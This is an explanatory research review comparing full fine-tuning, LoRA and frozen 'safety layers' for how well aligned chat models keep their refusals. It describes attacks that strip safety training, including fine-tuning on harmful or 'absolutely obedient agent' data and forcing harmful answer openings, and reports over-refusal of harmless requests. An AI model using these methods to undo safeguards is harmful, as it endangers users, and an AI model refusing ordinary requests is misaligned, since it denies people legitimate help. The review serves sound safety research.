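# Why updating every weight of an aligned chat model can weaken its refusals more than updating some of its layers

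## Full fine-tuning, partial unfreezing and what makes a comparison fair

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An aligned chat model is one that has been through both stages.

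Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. A hospital might fine-tune a chat model on medical questions, or a software firm might fine-tune one on its own code. This often weakens the model's refusals, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. One proposed remedy is to update only some of the network's layers. Experiments on this remedy have produced conflicting results, partly because they used different data, safety scores and training settings.

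### What each method allows to change

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chat models, is a stack of layers. Text enters as a list of vectors, one per token, and each layer modifies the vectors and passes them on. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, write the computation of one layer as

h′ = FFN(ATTN(h) + h) + ATTN(h) + h

where h is the vector that enters and h′ the vector that leaves. ATTN is the attention module, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. FFN is the feed-forward module, which transforms each token's vector on its own. The "+ h" terms are residual connections: they carry the input forward, so that a layer adds a correction to a running vector and does not write a new one from scratch. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

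Nearly all the weights in a layer are in seven matrices. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, *FinGPT-HPC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists four attention matrices of 4096 by 4096 (16.78 million weights each) and three feed-forward matrices of 4096 by 11,008 (45.09 million each). That makes about 202 million weights per layer and about 6.5 billion across the 32 layers. Most of the remaining weights, about 0.26 billion, are in the two tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

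Refusal training changes only the numbers in the matrices, not this architecture. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained the chat version of the model with supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding answers that people prefer) and a separate round of safety fine-tuning. The resulting model refuses harmful requests, but it is less clear how much of its ability to recognize harm is new. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of three models before and after alignment. The classifiers ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 91 to 94 percent of the time before alignment and 95 to 98 percent afterwards, which suggests that refusal training mostly connects an existing distinction to refusal. Li and colleagues, who instead compared angles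 between vectors, saw no such distinction before alignment.

In full fine-tuning, also called dense fine-tuning, every weight may change. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the training loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, written ΔW for a single matrix.

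Partial unfreezing updates only chosen layers. The developer freezes the others by setting their gradients to zero, so their weights stay the same. Li and colleagues freeze a contiguous group of middle layers, which they call "safety layers", and train the rest.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced a third method, low-rank adaptation, which keeps every original matrix fixed and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a correction of rank r to a matrix with n_in columns and n_out rows has r(n_in + n_out) trainable weights. For rank 16 and a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is 131,072, about 0.8 percent of the matrix's own weights.

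LoRA and partial unfreezing restrict training in different ways. Unfreezing 14 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers lets about 2.8 billion weights change freely and keeps the other 18 layers fixed. Rank-16 LoRA on all seven weight matrices in each layer trains only about 40 million weights, but it affects every layer. An experiment in which LoRA preserves refusals is therefore weak evidence that freezing layers would do the same.

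### Two scores for safety

Researchers test a model by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests and scoring the replies. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model explicitly declines, and a simple program can measure it. Lee and colleagues count a reply as a refusal when its first 400 characters match a phrase on a list, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the original model assigns the text a reasonably high probability. The second condition screens out most gibberish.

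The harmful rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of requests to which the model gives a harmful reply. A judge, usually another language model, rates each reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model built to classify unsafe content.

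The two rates need not add up to 100 percent. Lee and colleagues had both scores for 91,090 replies, and the scores conflicted on 9,653, or about one in ten. In 8,917 of these, the reply contained no refusal phrase but the judge rated it safe. For example, one damaged model, asked to teach people cyberbullying, answered that it is best to be respectful online, which doesn't explicitly refuse the request but doesn't help with it either. The other 736 replies matched a refusal phrase, but the judge rated them unsafe.

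After harmful fine-tuning (training on harmful requests with compliant answers), 7 percent of replies had no refusal phrase but were rated safe by the judge when the correction could change every layer. That share was 30 percent when Lee and colleagues froze the lower part of the network. Freezing may therefore seem to have done nothing if only the refusal rate is reported, but to have helped if only the harmful rate is reported.

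Neither score penalises a model that refuses everything. One attempted repair in the same experiments produced a model that refused 98 percent of harmful requests but also 66 percent of plainly harmless ones. Counting refusals of harmless requests as a third measure makes this kind of over-refusal visible.

### Why refusals are easy to move

Refusals tend to start with the same few phrases, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of the HEx-PHI instructions. Qi and colleagues investigated whether alignment training does much beyond producing such openings. They used a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without working refusals to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. At each position in an answer, they gave the instruction and the answer so far to an aligned model and to the pretrained model behind it, then compared the two predictions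 for the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, which means that once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

Qi and colleagues reduced the pretrained Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 percent, without changing any weights, by forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they forced the aligned version to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, its rate rose from near zero to 42.1 percent.

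Fine-tuning also has its largest effect at the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that the loss, the gradient and the change in predictions were all largest at the first token positions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. In another experiment, they added a penalty that kept predictions close to the original ones, mainly for the first five tokens. The rate after harmful fine-tuning was then 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty.

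The evidence is more mixed for benign fine-tuning, which uses data without harmful content. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions, then started the models' answers with a refusal opening such as "I'm sorry". This opening cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in a version with extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in a version with only 256 such examples.

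Which layers are unfrozen may matter less for refusals than one would expect. Every layer adds its output to the same running vector, and the final vector determines the first token of the reply. Training only has to make "Sure" more probable than "I" as that token, and a change in a low, middle or final layer could do that. This is an inference from the architecture; the experiments of Qi and colleagues concern positions in the text, not layers.

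Other training can make refusals less dependent on their opening words. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, and the success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, with training in stages, its measure of how strongly harmful text is suppressed at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is strong at an inserted marker for the start of the assistant's turn but weak at the answer's own tokens, so the model can contain the information without acting on it.

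### What freezing does to the safety loss

A standard approximation connects the update to the damage. Let the safety loss be a number that is low when the model gives proper refusals a high probability. Let Δ be the whole update, with the changes in all matrices strung together into one long vector. For a small update,

rise in safety loss ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss at the aligned weights and H is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move. The first term is the gradient times the update, and the second is half the update times the curvature times the update. Even a short move in a direction of high curvature raises the safety loss considerably.

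Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, keep only the second term. They assume that the aligned model is already optimal for the safety behaviour, which makes g zero, though they describe this assumption as idealised. For H they use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the weights. If g is not zero, a small update can either raise or lower the safety loss. If g is zero, the damage grows with the square of the update's length in a given direction.

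Freezing a layer sets its part of Δ to zero and removes every term that contains it. The other layers still have to learn the task, and they may change more to compensate. Lee and colleagues measured this in harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The average change in each trainable matrix was 1.09 to 1.25 times as large as in full fine-tuning when the lower 18 layers were frozen, and 1.14 to 1.28 times as large when the upper 18 were frozen.

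A toy network has two blocks, A and B, with one weight each. The safety loss has no gradient at the starting point, and its curvature is 10 for A and 1 for B. Fine-tuning changes A's weight by a and B's by b, and the task requires a + b = 1. The safety loss then rises by ½(10a² + b²).

| Training run | Move of A | Move of B | Rise in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks open, equal moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
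| Sensitive block A frozen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Insensitive block B frozen | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Freezing A cuts the damage by almost two thirds, and freezing B more than triples it. Partial unfreezing can therefore be safer or less safe than full fine-tuning, depending on which part is trained.

Plain gradient descent produces the equal split in the first row because moving A helps the task as much as moving B. A safer split would be a = 1/11 and b = 10/11, where the rise would be about 0.45, slightly less than the rise from freezing A. Full fine-tuning could therefore be the safest option in principle, but ordinary fine-tuning has no safety term that would favour this split. Full fine-tuning does better than freezing A only if A takes less than 2/11 of the total move, or about 18 percent. The example shows only what is possible, because real layers have millions of weights each and interact with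 one another, and a long update can leave the region where the approximation holds.

### What a comparison has to hold equal

Suppose that freezing B also slows learning, and that A has moved by only 0.5 when training stops. The safety loss has risen by 1.25, less than the 1.375 of full fine-tuning. Freezing B, the most damaging freeze in the table, now appears mildly protective, but only because the model has learned half the task. The first thing to match between training runs is therefore task gain, the improvement on the task being trained. An experimenter can train every run to the same task score, or plot safety against task gain for each run and compare the curves.

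Each arm also needs its own tuned learning rate, since a rate that suits a small LoRA correction can badly damage a model when all 7 billion weights are updated. Guo and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 20 for full fine-tuning, and 2 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 32 for LoRA. After 100 ordinary examples, the harmful rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 75.4 percent with full fine-tuning and 2.4 percent with LoRA. But full fine-tuning had also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0, while LoRA had left it at 68.2. After 5,000 examples the scores were 28.0 and 65.3, where random guessing among the four answers would score 25. Full fine-tuning had damaged the model's general ability as well as its refusals, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the harm came from updating every weight and how much came from a rougher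 training run.

A fair comparison must also use the same individual training examples. Guo and colleagues compared 100 random benign examples with the 100 whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. In the model with 256 extra safety examples, fine-tuning on the random set produced a harmful rate of 83.0 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for the selected set.

Results can vary even with identical data, because the random seed changes things such as the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed. A difference of that size between single runs of two methods is weak evidence that one is more harmful, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each method, using the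 same set of seeds.

Last, a fair comparison must account for the number of frozen layers. Freezing 18 of 32 layers removes more than half of the trainable weights, which might protect refusals whichever 18 layers are frozen. A matched freeze controls for this by freezing the same number of layers in another part of the network. Llama-2-7B's layers are all the same size, so matching the number of layers also matches the number of frozen weights.

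If a difference between full fine-tuning and partial unfreezing survives these controls, five explanations are open:

- Refusal depends on particular layers, as Li and colleagues argue for the middle ones, and full fine-tuning overwrites them.
- Full fine-tuning has more free parameters, and a smaller number would do less damage wherever they were.
- Full fine-tuning moves the weights further from their aligned values, in which case a lower learning rate should close much of the gap.
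- Changes in the lower layers distort the internal features that later layers need in order to respond to a harmful request with a refusal.
- The direction of the update matters more than its length, because the safety loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, a pattern for which Guo and colleagues report measurements.

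## Full fine-tuning against low-rank adapters

LoRA trains less than 1 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and a developer can apply both methods to the same model with the same examples. On harmful data, LoRA has usually removed refusals about as thoroughly as full fine-tuning, although it should be much safer if full fine-tuning weakens refusals because it leaves so many parameters free. On ordinary data, the results conflict, partly because of training settings unrelated to the number of free parameters.

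### The experiments that raised the question

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on three kinds of data:

- Explicitly harmful data, consisting of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They took the examples from a public collection of attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour.
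- Identity-shifting data, consisting of ten hand-written conversations with no harmful content. In half of them the model declares that it is "AOA", an absolutely obedient agent. In the other half it promises obedience and then does something harmless, such as explaining gravity.
- Benign data, from three popular training sets: Alpaca (about 50,000 instructions with machine-written answers), Dolly (about 14,600 examples by employees of the software firm Databricks) and LLaVA-Instruct (80,000 examples about images). They first removed safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly.

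GPT-4 rated each model's replies to HEx-PHI, a benchmark written for the study, from 1 to 5. The harmful rate counts only replies rated 5, in which the model fully carried out the request, so a broken model that produces nonsense gets a low harmful rate.

Full fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the harmful rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3 to 50.0 percent in five gradient steps. With 50 or 100 examples, the rate reached about 80 percent. The identity-shifting examples raised it from 0 to 72.1 percent after five passes through the data. Qi and colleagues also addressed the original model as AOA when testing it, so the prompt alone did not break its refusals. Benign data raised the rate less, from below 1 percent to 16.1, 12.1 and 18.8 percent after one pass through Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct respectively.

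In an appendix, Qi and colleagues repeated one experiment of each kind with LoRA and two other adapter methods. Prefix tuning trains vectors that act like extra tokens in front of the text when the model computes attention. LLaMA-Adapter works similarly, but adds a learned gate that controls how much influence the extra vectors have. Neither method changes the model's own weights.

| Training data | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
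|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% | 72.1% | 67.3% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |

With 100 harmful examples, LoRA did about as much damage as full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings of each method in this test, as an attacker would, so the result is closer to LoRA's worst case than to its effect at default settings. LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning did less damage on both the harmful and the identity-shifting data, which fits the idea that training fewer parameters does less harm. On Alpaca, however, all three adapter methods did more damage than full fine-tuning, which contradicts that idea.

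But the Alpaca comparison is uneven because Qi and colleagues followed the recommended settings for each method, using batches of 128 examples for full fine-tuning and 16 for the adapters. Smaller batches mean more updates in one pass through the data, about 3,100 for Alpaca compared with about 390. Another table reports full fine-tuning with the batch size reduced to 16 and the learning rate unchanged. Its harmful rate is 23.6 percent, compared with 25.2 percent for LoRA, a difference of about five replies out of 330. Across the batch sizes and two learning rates that Qi and colleagues tried, full fine-tuning on Alpaca produced harmful rates from 15.8 to 46.4 percent, so whether LoRA looks better or worse depends on which run it is compared with. They concluded only that the safety problem exists with all of the methods.

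### Harmful data since 2023

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that LoRA alone left the model refusing only about 1 percent of harmful requests.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on newer models. They collected 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained four chat models on them: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, GLM-4-9B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. They then asked each model 1,900 other harmful questions. Three judge models classified every reply, and the unsafety score is the share of replies that at least two of them classified as unsafe.

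Four of Zhang and colleagues' six methods use ordinary supervised training, which makes the harmful answer more probable. These are LoRA, two variants of it, and IA3, which trains only a few vectors that rescale the signals inside each layer. The other two methods, DPO and ORPO, also use the refusal, as an example of what the model should avoid. ORPO adds a penalty to the supervised objective that falls as the odds of the harmful answer rise relative to the odds of the refusal (an answer with probability p has odds p/(1 − p)). Zhang and colleagues trained DPO and ORPO through rank-16 LoRA corrections as well.

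ORPO did the most damage. The paper added a run of full fine-tuning with the supervised objective to test whether ORPO's objective or the number of trainable weights mattered more. That run's average unsafety score was 0.7108, below the 0.7544 of ORPO with LoRA. The paper concludes that training more parameters is not enough to overcome strong safety training.

That pair of runs differs in objective as well as in the number of free parameters, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. The same table contains the comparison that holds the objective fixed, between LoRA and full fine-tuning with supervised training:

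| Model | Before | LoRA, supervised | Full, supervised | LoRA, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3511 | 0.7358 | 0.7374 | 0.7579 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5311 | 0.7811 | 0.7916 | 0.7742 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.2484 | 0.7537 | 0.8011 | 0.6895 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0216 | 0.0889 | 0.5132 | 0.7958 |
| Average | 0.2881 | 0.5899 | 0.7108 | 0.7544 |

On average, full fine-tuning was worse than LoRA by 0.12. Nearly nine tenths of that gap comes from Gemma-2-9B. Without Gemma, the averages are 0.757 for LoRA and 0.777 for full fine-tuning, and on Llama-3.1-8B the two methods differ by about three replies out of 1,900. ORPO's lead over full fine-tuning disappears without Gemma.

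Supervised LoRA barely affected Gemma's refusals, while full fine-tuning broke about half of them. LoRA has enough free parameters to undo Gemma's safety training, because ORPO trained a correction of the same rank, 16, and reached 0.7958. Supervised LoRA training didn't produce such a change in five passes through the data. The additional free parameters in full fine-tuning may have made one easier to reach, or the model may have learned the harmful answers more thoroughly for some other reason.

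Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens on Gemma. This technique applies the model's output matrix to the vectors between layers to show which word the model would predict at each layer. On one harmful prompt, the original model predicted words such as "sorry" and "apologize" from layer 27 onwards. The LoRA model did too, but the ORPO model predicted words from a harmful answer from layer 30. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single prompt, but it agrees with the scores.

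The comparison has two gaps. Zhang and colleagues list a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for supervised training but no separate one for full fine-tuning, and they report results on general ability only for the adapter methods. Any experiment that trains on harmful data is also hard to interpret, because learning to answer harmful questions is almost the same thing as losing refusals. A method that learns slowly will therefore look safe. IA3, for instance, raised the average unsafety score only from 0.2881 to 0.3599, which could mean that it protects refusals or only that it learned little from the 390 examples.

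### Ordinary data

Benign fine-tuning makes it possible to separate learning a task from weakening refusals, because a model can learn to write code or answer science questions without becoming more willing to help with a crime. It is also the kind of fine-tuning most developers do.

LoRA does not reliably preserve refusals. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that LoRA and two of its variants weakened the safety of four chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when the training data had no harmful content. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised average rates of harmful responses from 1–5 percent to 19–31 percent, with the worst results after training on instruction-following and common-sense data.

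LoRA training can also make a model refuse more often. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA on benign data raised the refusal rate of a three-billion-parameter Llama model from 82 to 95 percent, though the model may have started to refuse harmless requests as well. When explicitly harmful examples made up 5 percent of the training data, 94 to 96 percent of harmful requests succeeded after LoRA training. In that experiment, a small change in the data mattered far more than the low rank of the update.

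Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025). They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on about 20,800 ordinary conversations, using LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning. The last two put trained vectors in front of the user's text. After discarding models that crashed or could no longer hold a conversation, they tested the remaining 235 on HEx-PHI, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

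Safety did not change in a consistent direction across the tests. The share of safe replies fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA3 tended to leave safety unchanged or slightly better, while prompt tuning and P-tuning more often made it worse. P-tuning lowered safety in all 11 categories of harm. The results also depended heavily on the model. Gemma was the only one with a significant average decline, and Mistral's results varied the most.

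The prompt-tuning result doesn't fit the parameter explanation well. Prompt tuning trains only the vectors placed in front of the text and leaves the network's weights unchanged, yet safety fell in seven of the 11 categories. Taraghi and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that these vectors may bypass the model's safeguards, while adapters leave the safeguards more intact. The result does show that a method can weaken refusals by training very few numbers, without changing the network's weights.

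The mild LoRA results need some caution because some of the runs may have changed the models very little. Taraghi and colleagues used rank 4, and four of their six training settings had a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate Guo and colleagues used for LoRA. However, the two settings with a much higher rate did not show a consistent difference in safety. In an additional test on programming instructions, with 96 more models, overall safety did fall significantly.

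These later tests don't settle how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning on benign data, because their results cover only adapters. Taraghi and colleagues cite the 2023 experiments as a sign that some adapter methods may be even more disruptive than full fine-tuning, but that interpretation relies on the Alpaca comparison, which used unequal batch sizes. Guo and colleagues tested both methods on ordinary data. The large gap they found in LoRA's favour is the strongest evidence for the parameter explanation, but their full fine-tuning also damaged the model's general knowledge. With Alpaca at equal batch sizes, the two methods had nearly equal results.

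### What research on forgetting adds

A network that learns a new task often loses some of what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as an example of this. To prevent it, the paper adapts methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on one task after another. If a model loses refusals in the same way it loses other skills, experiments on forgetting are relevant even when they contain no harmful requests.

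*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), is the best-known comparison of the two methods. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using both instruction examples and much larger collections of raw text, then measured forgetting with common-sense and science questions. At the usual low ranks, LoRA improved less than full fine-tuning on the new subject but lost less accuracy on the other questions. The updates from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA updates, so a typical adapter could not fully reproduce them.

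"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" supports the view that LoRA is gentler than full fine-tuning, but LoRA may forget less only because it learns less. If so, a developer could get a similar benefit by stopping full fine-tuning earlier. The experiments also started from the pretrained model, which had no refusal training to forget.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, examined the trained weights using the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the input, produces one direction in the output, and has a strength called its singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing strong parts, while LoRA often added new strong parts whose directions were almost at right angles to the existing ones. This happened even when both models performed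 equally well on the new task. They called these new parts "intruder dimensions".

Shuttleworth and colleagues confirmed that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning overall, but they traced much of its forgetting to the intruder dimensions. When they reduced the singular values of these dimensions after training, the model got better at predicting ordinary text again and lost little of the new skill. A low-rank update can therefore have few parameters and still change the weights a lot in a few directions. This might help explain why LoRA training on harmful data removes refusals so easily, although they did not test refusals.

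*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) studies the reverse case, teaching models already trained for mathematical and scientific reasoning to refuse harmful requests. It compares full fine-tuning with LoRA and reports that LoRA avoids the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that can accompany safety training. The result agrees with Biderman and colleagues that LoRA disturbs old skills less, but because refusal is the new skill here, it cannot show how well existing refusals survive further fine-tuning.

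### A mathematics score presented as a safety result

*The Fine-Tuning Trap* (Nair and Tao, 2026) makes the most direct claim that full fine-tuning overwrites safety. Nair and Tao trained five small models, from 135 million to about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and its variant DoRA. Full fine-tuning did badly on the smallest models. SmolLM2-360M, for example, solved 11.5 percent of problems like those in the training set before training, 9.2 percent after full fine-tuning and 14.8 percent after LoRA. But on Gemma-2B, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on all four mathematics tests.

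The safety claim concerns Qwen2.5-0.5B, a chat model with half a billion parameters. After full fine-tuning, it scored 0.00 percent on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems with varied phrasing. Nair and Tao interpret this score as a collapse of the model's alignment. They argue that full fine-tuning flattened the parts of the weights responsible for safety, while adapters leave those parts alone. They conclude that firms in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare must use adapters.

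But SVAMP contains no harmful requests, and Nair and Tao did not run a refusal test. In one of their examples, a packet holds 23 chocolates, of which 12 are dark and the rest milk. The fully fine-tuned model added the two numbers instead of subtracting, and answered that there were 35 milk chocolates. This error doesn't show whether the model would still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

The score is also weak evidence of a collapse in mathematics. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved only 2.33 percent of the SVAMP problems before training and 1.00 percent after LoRA. These figures fit a test of 300 questions, with seven correct answers from the original model, three from the LoRA model and none from the fully fine-tuned model. If a lower SVAMP score meant lost safety, the LoRA model would also have lost more than half of its safety. The original model solved 35.63 percent of GSM8K, a set of problems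 that need several steps. It should therefore solve more than 2.33 percent of SVAMP's simpler problems, so the low SVAMP scores may well reflect the format of the answers or how the scoring program read them.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals while preserving most of its ability. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, its harmful rate was 91.8 percent, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness rated out of 10, fell only from 8.00 to 7.46. The model even improved on some legal tasks that required free-form answers. Measuring a drop in ability is therefore a poor substitute for testing refusals.

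Nair and Tao explain their results with intruder dimensions, which they say full fine-tuning produces and LoRA filters out. Shuttleworth and colleagues had found the reverse. Nair and Tao measured the size of the gradients during training, which was much larger for full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Larger gradients may indicate less stable training, but they do not show which directions in the weights changed or whether any of those directions were related to safety.

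### From low rank to frozen layers

Fine-tuning on harmful data with LoRA removed most refusals from three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, even though it trained less than 1 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Freezing 18 of a model's 32 layers leaves about 44 percent of the weights in its layers trainable. If such a freeze preserves refusals when the model is trained on harmful data, the smaller number of trainable parameters is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

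LoRA is much less useful than partial unfreezing for finding out which layers matter, because it normally changes all of them. A rank-16 correction to a 4096 by 4096 matrix can change the output in at most 16 independent directions, whatever the input. Partial unfreezing trains the whole matrix in the layers it updates, so it can change the output in all 4096.

If refusals depend on a few middle layers, LoRA could still remove them because it adds corrections to those layers too, while freezing those layers could protect the refusals. If LoRA preserves refusals in some benign setting, the reason might be the low rank, a smaller update, or an update that happens to avoid the directions that matter for safety. Safe LoRA, for example, changes the direction of the correction without unfreezing any weights. None of these explanations implies that full-rank training of half the layers would be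 equally harmless.

Comparing runs that train different layers but the same number of parameters can separate the effect of which layers are trained from the effect of how many parameters are trained. This also works with LoRA if the experimenter adds adapters only to chosen layers, as in one of the 2026 experiments.

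## An experiment that froze the middle layers

Li and colleagues provide the most direct published support for updating only some layers. They searched four chat models for the layers that matter most to refusal, then fine-tuned each model on the same data both with all weights trainable and with those layers frozen. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct have 32 layers, and Google's gemma-2b-it has 18. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer of a 32-layer model is layer 31.

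### Where harmful and ordinary requests part

Li and colleagues put every request into the same template, which ends with "Response:". The last token of the prompt is therefore always the colon, and its vector is the same for every request when it enters layer 0. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at that position to predict the first word of either a refusal or an answer. The vectors for harmful and ordinary requests must diverge somewhere between those two points.

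To find out where, Li and colleagues ran 100 ordinary and 100 malicious requests through each model and recorded the vector at the last position after every layer. They then drew 500 random pairs and compared the two vectors in each pair by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two ordinary requests on different subjects also drift apart as they pass through the network, so the comparison needs a baseline. For each layer, they calculated

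gap = average of [angle(ordinary, malicious) − angle(ordinary, another ordinary)]

The gap is close to zero in the first few layers, opens somewhere in the middle of the network, widens quickly and then levels off. All four models showed this pattern, and it barely changed when Li and colleagues used each model's own chat template. The pretrained versions of the two Llama models and Gemma had no visible gap at any layer (Microsoft has not released a pretrained Phi-3). Li and colleagues concluded that alignment training creates the layers that recognize malicious requests.

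The measurement doesn't quite support that conclusion. An angle summarizes thousands of numbers, so a difference confined to a few directions hardly changes it. The classifiers of Lee and colleagues can weight each direction differently, and they distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well even before alignment. Both results can be right if alignment training enlarges an existing distinction. The gap would then show where the distinction becomes large, which may not be where it first appears.

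### Finding the edges of the range

The gap gives only an approximate range, so Li and colleagues refined it by multiplying all the weights in a group of neighbouring layers by a constant α close to 1, without any training. An α above 1 generally increases the effect of those layers' corrections to the running vector. Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3 by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious requests it answered from 29 to 9, out of 520. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9. The model already refused nearly all the requests, so this count can't be used to tell whether layer 6 belongs in the range.

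They therefore counted refusals of harmless requests. Chat models sometimes refuse a question such as how to kill a process on a computer, because it contains a dangerous-sounding verb. Li and colleagues collected 721 requests of this kind, of which the unmodified Llama-2 refused 169. They moved the upper edge of the scaled range until the number of refusals peaked, then did the same with the lower edge. With α at 1.15, the search on Llama-2 went as follows:

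| Search for the upper edge | Refusals | Search for the lower edge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 9–12 | 187 | Layers 8–14 | 263 |
| Layers 9–13 | 227 | Layers 7–14 | 268 |
| **Layers 9–14** | **237** | **Layers 6–14** | **297** |
| Layers 9–15 | 218 | Layers 5–14 | 189 |
| Layers 9–16 | 219 | Layers 4–14 | 202 |

The same procedure gave a range for each model, which divides the network into three parts:

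| Model | Earlier layers | Safety layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0–5 | 6–12 | 13–31 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15–31 |
| gemma-2b-it | 0–5 | 6–11 | 12–17 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0–10 | 11–15 | 16–31 |

Li and colleagues ran the search twice for Phi-3, and both searches picked layers 11 to 15, which is reassuring. Weakening these layers with an α of 0.8 lowered the number of refusals from 270 to 149, the lowest count of any range they tried. Strengthening them with an α of 1.2 raised it to 368, the highest.

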